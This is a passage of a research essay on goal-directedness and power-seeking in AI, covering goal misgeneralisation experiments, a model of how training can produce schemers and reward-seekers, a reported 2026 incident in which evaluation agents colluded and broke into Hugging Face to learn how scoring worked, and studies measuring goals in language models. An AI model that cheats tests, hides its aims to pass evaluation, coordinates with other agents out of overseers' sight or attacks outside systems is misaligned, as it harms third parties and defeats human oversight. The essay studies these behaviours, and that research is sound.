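Training and customer demand may produce agents that plan and persist, but their goals might still not extend beyond the current task. Ngo includes scale among his six criteria because an agent has reason to seek power only if its goals are large enough for power to help. For example, controlling a factory would be of little use to an agent whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet by five o'clock.

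Developers train AI in short episodes, and Shah noted that training selects against an agent that gives up reward within an episode for something after it ends. Developers can't wait a century to score an AI's actions, so an AI that cares about the next century must have acquired that goal some other way, most obviously by extending goals it learned on small tasks.

### Goals made of concepts

Ngo thought in 2020 that goals learned on small tasks would probably extend to large ones. He thought an agent's goals are made of the concepts it thinks with, so when a concept applies to something new, the goal does too. For example, an agent might learn to keep the shelves full in a simulated shop with 20 shelves. If it has formed a general concept of stock, it will probably also want full shelves in a real warehouse with 20,000. Ngo compared this to discovering that your whole life has been a simulation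 and stepping out into a similar real world, where you would presumably still want good food and fulfilling relationships.

Some concepts apply at any scale, so goals based on them might extend from small tasks to large ones. An agent that always earned reward by gathering resources might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible. Agents that learned by competing in a small arena might keep trying to outdo each other at a global scale.

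Ngo's main evidence was human ambition. Our ancestors lived in small groups, and evolution never favoured those who cared about events on the other side of the world or several centuries ahead. Yet people now spend their lives trying to change the world through science, business or politics, and a few hope to affect it for millennia. This shows that goals can extend beyond the conditions that produced them. Humans are only one case, though, and many people have no such ambitions.

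Ngo also expected researchers to encourage goals learned on small tasks to extend to large ones, because jobs like running a company take too long to train on directly. An AI chief executive would need the ability and the motivation to choose actions based on their effects over years.

Predicting how far a goal will extend requires knowing which concepts the agent has, how they apply to new cases, and how the agent will reason about them. Ngo admitted that this looks intractable. Even human reasoning can lead to extreme conclusions, as the history of philosophy shows.

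### The mathematician and the ten coffees

When a reader raised the paperclip and Riemann examples, Ngo's main reply was that they leave out the most important part, which is what it means to "give an AI a goal".

Suppose developers reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem. During training it can only think, and has no chance to acquire computers or money. The AI may have learned the goal of solving maths problems by any means possible, or the goal of solving them by thinking about them. It would earn the same rewards with either goal. An AI with the first goal will take over more computers if it gets the chance, while an AI with the second will carry on thinking.

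The reader objected that humans launched rockets even though nobody had trained them to. Ngo meant only that we can't assume an AI has learned the "any means" version of the goal, not that it can never do what it had no chance to do in training.

Ngo thought that people usually have the more limited version. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table has a particular cup and table in mind, and a rough idea of the kind of action involved. If they had to bring about world peace first, they would give up. Ngo attributed this to concepts depending on context, rather than to good values. He thought people can tell when the context has changed radically.

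His other example was ordering coffee. Suppose one order has a 98% chance of arriving, and ordering ten coffees raises the chance of getting at least one to 99%. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to having coffee and 0 to not having it, and cares about nothing else, will order ten, because that raises its expected utility from 0.98 to 0.99. This is like Bostrom's agent, which never stops counting its 32 paperclips.

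Hardly anyone orders ten coffees, and Ngo gave two possible reasons. One is that people care about other things, such as money. At $4 a cup, nine extra coffees cost $36 and raise the chance of getting a coffee by one percentage point, which is worth it only to someone who values a coffee at $3,600 or more. The other is that people are just getting a coffee, not trying to maximize their chance of having one, so they might not order ten even if the extra nine were free. Some people treat all their goals this way, and Ngo saw no reason why an AI couldn't.

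The reader suspected that such restraint requires common sense, and that assuming an AI has common sense comes close to assuming that it is already safe. Ngo answered that it may be hard to train a capable AI that lacks common sense, since an AI that learns to follow instructions will score well only if it understands what people mean by them. His argument seems right about understanding, and later language models support it. But an AI can understand what people mean by a request without limiting its own goal accordingly.

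Some people have goals with what Ngo called an "ignore context" tag attached, and he was unsure whether training would produce goals like these or more limited ones by default. He thought limited goals were more natural for tasks like managing one factory or solving one maths problem.

Another reader replied that the two mathematicians differ in agency and not in their goals, a distinction that affects what to expect as AI improves. If the mathematicians differ only in agency, the harmless one could become dangerous when its developers give it tools and better planning, even if its goals stay the same. If their goals differ, a cleverer version of the harmless one will still sit and think. The coffee example gives Ngo some support, because a person who orders one coffee knows how to order ten. But Ngo's list counts failing to consider available plans as a lack of agency, so the second reader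 could explain the coffee drinker's behavior by a lack of agency too.

### Coins, keys and shields

Experiments soon showed that a trained system can carry a goal into new situations, and that this goal may be the wrong one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of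 levels, barely more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent.

Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The coin had always been beside that wall. The agent kept running to the right instead of stopping in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. If it had a goal, that goal was closer to "go right" than to "get to the end", and going right has no natural stopping point.

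Another experiment is closer to the worry about power, because the agent seems to have learned to pursue a means as an end. It moved through a maze containing keys and locked chests, and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless, but the agent often went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.

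Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contains probably the most direct test of whether goals learned on short tasks extend to longer ones. The agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when a monster caught it, unless it had a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappeared. Shields earned no points themselves.

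The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested them all on 200. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so it makes sense to collect shields. Later, the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and only apples matter. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples, though they shifted somewhat towards apples. Those trained on 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

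An agent's own skill can also take it outside the conditions in which it learned. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back on empty land, the agent never recovered.

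These results support Ngo's view that a goal depends on which concept the agent learned, and that rewards alone may not determine that concept. They are weaker evidence about scale. The agent with the shields kept up an old habit for eight times as long, without planning eight times as far ahead. Langosco and colleagues explicitly did not claim to have found learned optimisers. Shah and colleagues defined a goal by behaviour, without requiring anything inside the network to represent it. They also noted that they had designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

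More varied training easily fixed several of these failures. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. Doing the same for large-scale goals is harder, because developers would need to anticipate the relevant situations and create realistic episodes in which an AI could gain real power.

Shah and colleagues imagined an AI that writes software, which people approve piece by piece by clicking a button marked "merge". The AI learns to want the clicks. For years the best way to get them is to write good software, but eventually the AI becomes capable enough to steal money and bribe people to click. The researchers did not expect events to happen this way, though they knew of no technical reason why they couldn't. The story assumes that the AI learned to get clicks by any means, the assumption Ngo questioned.

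### How training can hide the scale of a goal

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, explains why good behaviour in training reveals little about an AI's ambitions. It treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what the AI does. Training strengthens a pattern if the actions it favours earn reward. So to predict an AI's motivations, one can ask which motivations would have led to actions that strengthened those same motivations.

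Consider a coding agent that earns reward for passing automatic tests and for pleasing another model that grades its work. Very different motivations could earn the highest score:

- It may want the reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- It may be deceptively aligned in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, scoring well now so that it can gain power later for some distant goal. The essay calls this a schemer.
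- It may have a jumble of narrow motivations, such as making tests pass when there are tests and flattering the grader when there is a grader. The essay calls this a kludge.

The schemer, the reward-seeker and the kludge all produce the same code in training. If a company then gives the agent access to its computers for a month, the schemer will look for lasting power, the reward-seeker will look for whatever determines its score, and the kludge may well keep writing code much as before.

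Since rewards can't separate these motivations, other influences help determine which one a model learns. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which gives training more ways to produce a schemer. Narrow motivations are faster because they need less reasoning, but they help little on unfamiliar tasks, so varied training favours more general ones. The text a model learned from before reinforcement learning also affects its motivations.

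Developers test their models before release. Suppose they credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motive, while a competent schemer would refuse in order to be released. Such tests may therefore remove AIs with small goals more reliably than AIs with large ones.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) asks whether an AI that wants only reward would care just about the current episode or also about rewards that other copies of it receive. People write about an AI model under a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, which might lead the AI to care about all of them. But training can penalise this. For example, if a model is rewarded in one episode for honestly reporting how it cheated in another, it loses reward by covering up the cheating so that future copies can use the same trick.

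The essay tentatively gives a 55% probability that a reward-seeking AI would care only about the current episode, 25% that it would also care about later episodes but hide this to avoid being changed, and 20% that it would care about later episodes and not hide it. These are one person's estimates, and they apply only to AIs that want reward for its own sake. An AI that cares about later episodes may still care about only the next few, not about the next few centuries.

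In May 2026, the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* conceded that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its goals, which might be the main source of its motivations. The model also leaves out culture, which accounts for much of what people want. People who hope to influence the next millennium usually got the idea from other people, so Ngo's comparison with human ambition may be a better guide to what could happen to AIs that remember, reflect and learn from each other than to what training does to a single network.

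### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents learned from each other in an incident that tested whether agents keep to the context of a small task. OpenAI was evaluating its models on hacking exercises and had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release.

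OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. These agents soon found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

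The goal was apparently just a passing score on a test, but to reach it hundreds of agents worked together for days and broke into another company's systems. Ngo had argued that only agents with large-scale goals would want power, but this suggests that an agent with a modest goal can want it too, if it meets an obstacle that power might remove.

The coffee example helps to explain why. Ordering ten coffees raises the chance of success from 98% to 99%, and most people don't bother. An agent given an impossible exercise cannot pass honestly, so even a small chance of passing by other means is an improvement. Ngo's person with the cup would have given up at this point. The agents didn't give up, although they had the common sense to see what was wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of those that had been on the message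 board for at least four hours beforehand joined in anyway. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader wanted to honour one agent that had judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The incident provides little evidence that the agents had lasting goals. One of the main organisers seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful for scoring. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, partly for this reason, though many agents had also stopped running at the same moment. A competent schemer would probably have avoided such a conspicuous attack, because getting caught would make its release less likely. The behaviour looks more like reward-seeking or a strong habit of getting past obstacles.

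Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own exercise, or set up ways to send information to other agents after their own run had ended. One called this altruistic in its reasoning. An agent that cared only about reward in its own episode would have no reason to do either. But the sacrifice was often small, because the agents that organised these experiments looked for volunteers that had little time left or already expected to fail. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work together in some situations, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

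Wijk and colleagues inferred these motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. There was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it. They warned that the analysing agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

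It also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If this helped them score well, the agents in July were partly repeating, on a larger scale, something that training had already rewarded. In that case, their willingness to cooperate and cheat was not a new extension of a goal learned on small tasks, although the attack on an outside company may have been.

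## Can goal-directedness be measured in language models?

Investigators had to infer the goals of the agents that attacked Hugging Face from what the agents wrote as they worked. Controlled experiments involve less guesswork because researchers set the goal and know the best action at each step. Several groups have run such experiments since 2024. Like Ngo, they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, though they did not design their tests around his six criteria.

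### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues based a score on the intentional stance. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

They illustrated this with a mouse that has cheese either to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who assumes the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. Each observer's result is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse did, averaged over many runs. The random guesser gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the other observer gets 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

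A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, while one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

This score is hard to apply to a language model because researchers must first decide what the goal could be about. If the goal could be about the model's own words, any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the highest possible score, since some utility function ranks exactly those words first. Shah's twitching robot was a maximiser in the same trivial sense. But if researchers leave out what the model is pursuing, the score will be too low.

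The score also mixes effort with skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese very much and still go the wrong way half the time.

### Stacking blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from skill. Rohin Shah was one of the co-authors. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculated it as

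(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Picking two blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and knowing every height exactly would raise the average to 17.5 cm. The model can measure well enough to average 17 cm, but it averages only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. The score is below 1 because the model loses half a centimetre by not measuring as well as it can. It loses another half centimetre because its measuring ability is limited, but this doesn't affect the score.

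The researchers estimated what a model could do by testing each skill separately. For the tower task, they asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the whole task 10,000 times, adding similar errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
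- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** choose such a division and also build it, move by move. Each move has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

Measurements were noisy, so repeating them helped. A single reading of a 9 cm block would typically be off by about 0.9 cm, but the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm.

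The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results may have been within the margin of error of full use.

Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then, without taking more, built its towers from inaccurate heights. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

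The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test where a tower of blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. But every task involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues thought that confirming this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of areas.

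Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at building tall towers when instructed to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring skill allowed.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that measures each block once might be pursuing that objective at the expense of the tower. The researchers compared this to people and animals, who always weigh a task against other things, such as saving energy.

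A high score also doesn't show how far a model would go to reach a goal, because none of the tasks gave it a chance to build a better tower by breaking a rule. The highest score may not be desirable either. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra improved on laziness but fell short on staying within its authority.

All eight models are now old. Companies have since trained models to work on projects for hours, so current ones would probably measure more carefully on tasks this small. The researchers also tried some models that reason at length before acting, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

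### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a somewhat newer model that does reason before acting. They chose GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, so they could examine its internal calculations as well as its behaviour. The model received a text map of a grid showing the walls, its position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time.

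The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. Its success therefore depended on how hard the route was, and apparently not on quirks of the layout.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It nearly always reached the goal anyway, and only about 3% of its moves were worse than the best available. Of those worse moves, 75% went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance.

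In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in an identical grid without a key.

The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues studied also collected keys it didn't need, after its training had made keys worth collecting. Arghal and colleagues suggested a less direct cause for GPT-OSS-20B, which may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, associations from training can interfere with a goal given in a prompt, even on a task this simple.

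### Reading a map and a plan inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn on a grid may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. It is often impossible to tell which from behaviour alone, so Arghal and colleagues looked for the model's internal representation of the grid.

The researchers used probes, which are small separate networks that predict something from a model's internal numbers at some point in its calculation. Here, the probes predicted what was in each square. The better of two types was right for about 70% of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was much worse at finding walls. The model therefore seems to have a rough map that includes what matters most for the task.

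If the goal is to the right but the model's internal map places it above, moving up is a mistake on the real grid but the best move on the map. On average, 58% of the mistaken moves were best moves on the map that the probe recovered. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some mistakes would also be best moves on a randomly distorted map.

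The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map (about 87% versus 82.5%), which is odd if the model was steering by that map. Arghal and colleagues attributed this to their having reduced blurred positions to single squares. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the recovered map fitted the moves better than the real grid did, though allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

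Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got five moves in a row right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, since routes often continue in the same direction. The results show that the model had some information about its next few moves, but they are weak evidence of a long plan.

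Reasoning also made the map harder to recover. The share of squares the probe identified correctly fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the grid to choosing a move.

None of this proves that the model uses the map, so the researchers tested it by replacing some of the model's internal numbers with numbers from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. They left open whether the map causes the behaviour.

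### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard doubted that better experiments of either kind could make goal-directedness an objective property. One problem is deciding how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat before nightfall. Researchers can test some of these possibilities by replacing the cheddar with mozzarella, but finer distinctions always remain untested.

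Goal-directedness is harder to measure when there are other agents. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one turns away from it. The second mouse has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the first may be anticipating this. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Methods that treat everything except one agent as passive surroundings avoid this, but they would be poorly suited to a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents influenced each other.

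Rajcic and Søgaard also doubted that looking inside a system would show whether it is goal-directed, because different networks can achieve the same thing in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to identify each one's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance.

This is a reason to doubt that a probe built for one model would work on another, but it doesn't contradict the grid experiments. Arghal and colleagues looked for one kind of information in a single network as it worked, which is much easier than recognising a goal from the weights of networks trained separately.

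A goal may not be entirely inside the system either. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. We might still say that it is looking for cheese, but only because the yellow things around it happen to be cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard proposed watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. They accepted that existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They also thought that Everitt and colleagues' method might avoid some problems by accounting for a system's abilities. The disagreement over measurement is therefore smaller than their title suggests. A score that depends on the choice of goal and environment can still show that one model makes more use of its abilities than another on the same test.

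### What past behaviour can predict

Shah's test of goal-directedness was whether a goal predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt, who had all worked on the block-stacking study, proved that such predictions have limits even for an ideal agent. They assumed that the agent has a model of how the world works, always chooses what that model implies is best, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. They also assumed that observers can see its choices, the results, and how much it values each result.

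In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that brings their blood pressure to a particular level. Only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure, and nobody knows how the AI predicts the other 60% would respond if a drug brought them to it.

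Two very different models of the disease fit everything that observers have seen:

| | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The AI may have learned either model. Watching it treat more of the original patients won't show which, because both models predict the same results for them.

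Observers can sometimes prove from the AI's past behaviour that it will not make a certain choice. They are more likely to succeed if the new circumstances were common in the original setting, or if they have seen the AI in several environments. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, they can't rule out any choice.

Predictions about an AI's behaviour become less certain if it has learned a different goal from the one observers think they are measuring. Observers can still draw some conclusions if the two goals are closely related, but if they know nothing about the relationship, they cannot use past behaviour to predict the AI's choices in a new setting. Deceptive alignment is a difficult case for this reason. Bellot and colleagues thought researchers could make better predictions if they knew more about the AI's internal model of the world.

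### Consistent preferences in larger models

An agent with one stable goal should also make consistent choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first.

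The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain a model's answers. Because models don't always answer the same way, each outcome had an average utility and a spread around it. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and property rights 0.4, and the difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of 1. The model should then choose the parrot about 73% of the time. If one set of utilities correctly predicts most of the model's choices, its preferences are fairly consistent.

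Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a circle like the one in the money pump. Random answers would produce a circle 25% of the time, since comparing each pair in a set of three gives 8 possible combinations of answers, 2 of which are circular.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued gambles at their expected utility. Larger models came closer to doing so, even when the question didn't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average for the individual candidates.

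Larger models also seemed to value some situations as a means to others. When a situation was likely to lead to a good outcome, they tended to give it a correspondingly high utility. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

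This is more informative than the fact that every policy maximises some utility function. The researchers chose ordinary events as the outcomes in advance, so a model could easily have failed the tests. The results fit Grace's idea of a force towards consistency, although they don't show what causes it. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike with size, and suspected this was because the models had learned from much of the same text.

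However, the method can't settle Thornley's question about incomplete preferences, because the models had to choose one option each time, even if they had no preference.

Critics pointed out that the models' preferences can change with the wording of the question. In one result, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One of the researchers agreed in an online discussion that the models had no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought such exchange rates much closer to one for one. Another reader objected that the painting test showed only that two ways of asking about the same preferences gave similar answers, which is far from showing that a model works to maximise something.

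Later research supports both the finding and the doubts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic test on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. A model may therefore rank outcomes consistently but do little to act on that ranking.

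Asking models for numbers tests their consistency more strictly than asking for rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various things. If a model judges that someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a chair, it should also judge that they would pay $20 to swap the chair for the lamp. The models' answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise faithfully. The models were judging another person's preferences, so these results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. But they suggest that a model can rank things consistently without being consistent about how much each is worth, and an expected-utility maximiser needs those amounts to choose between gambles.

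### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at consistency in models' mistakes. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction, while one that is simply unreliable should go wrong differently each time. The researchers used a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average.

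Hägele and colleagues called the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose two models estimate the length of a 10 cm plank. The first always answers 12, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 4. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0. The second answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. It is right on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 4, which makes its error-incoherence 1.

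The researchers ran models at least 30 times on most questions, including science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

This could simply be because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more random errors, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same science question or programming task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more random.

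Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions but at least as random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

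Random errors are easier to correct when someone can combine several attempts. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter and leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent that has deleted a file usually can't go back and average over several attempts.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI working on complex tasks is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They worried, however, that systematic error would come to dominate when the training objective is itself wrong.

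The conclusion drew a lot of criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the researchers switched between their technical sense of "incoherent" and the ordinary one. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 3 and a variance of 1, while a larger one has 0.4 and 0.6. The share of error due to variance rises from 25% to 60%, so the larger model is more incoherent in the technical sense. But its answers vary less than the small model's, and few people would call it more incoherent in the ordinary sense.

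RobertM also thought the experiments couldn't support conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* likewise argued that the experiments didn't settle whether the conclusion was true. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepted the main observation but argued that the measure combined at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. A commenter on RobertM's post doubted that capable agents were becoming less coherent, because companies were competing to build agents that could stay on task for longer.

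These criticisms of what the results show seem largely right. A model can consistently choose the same wrong answer to a science question without having a wrong goal. An agent that makes different errors in different runs may still have a goal within each run, since it could work single-mindedly towards one thing in one run and another in the next. Ngo's criterion of coherence is about whether the whole system works towards one plan, so such an agent could score highly on it even if its behaviour varied greatly between runs.

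The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't look much like an industrial accident. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and hundreds of them went wrong in the same way. They were communicating, so they don't count as hundreds of independent tests, but the same would be true of many future agents that work in groups.

### How much of Ngo's list the tests cover

The experiments cover Ngo's six criteria very unevenly:

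- **Self-awareness** remains untested. A probe could find GPT-OSS-20B's position on the grid, but the model could know this without understanding that it is a program on a computer that someone can switch off.
- **Planning** has had some direct tests, over short distances. The longest plan that Arghal and colleagues tried to recover was ten moves, and Everitt and colleagues never used more than five blocks in their main tasks.
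- **Consequentialism** has had partial tests. The models that Mazeika and colleagues studied valued gambles and intermediate steps according to what they might lead to, but mostly in answers to hypothetical questions. These tests did not make a model choose between keeping a rule and achieving its goal.
- **Scale** is almost untested. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, but a preference about imaginary money doesn't show whether distant effects influence what a model does.
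- **Coherence** has had an indirect test, since a model that measures carelessly when it is also building a tower is not putting all its abilities into the plan. Hägele and colleagues measured variation between runs, which is a different thing. Neither experiment tested whether a model keeps the same goal for days.
- **Flexibility** has had tests with small disruptions, such as random moves and a fallen tower. In those cases the model could return to its original plan, so they don't show how well it would replace a plan that no longer worked.
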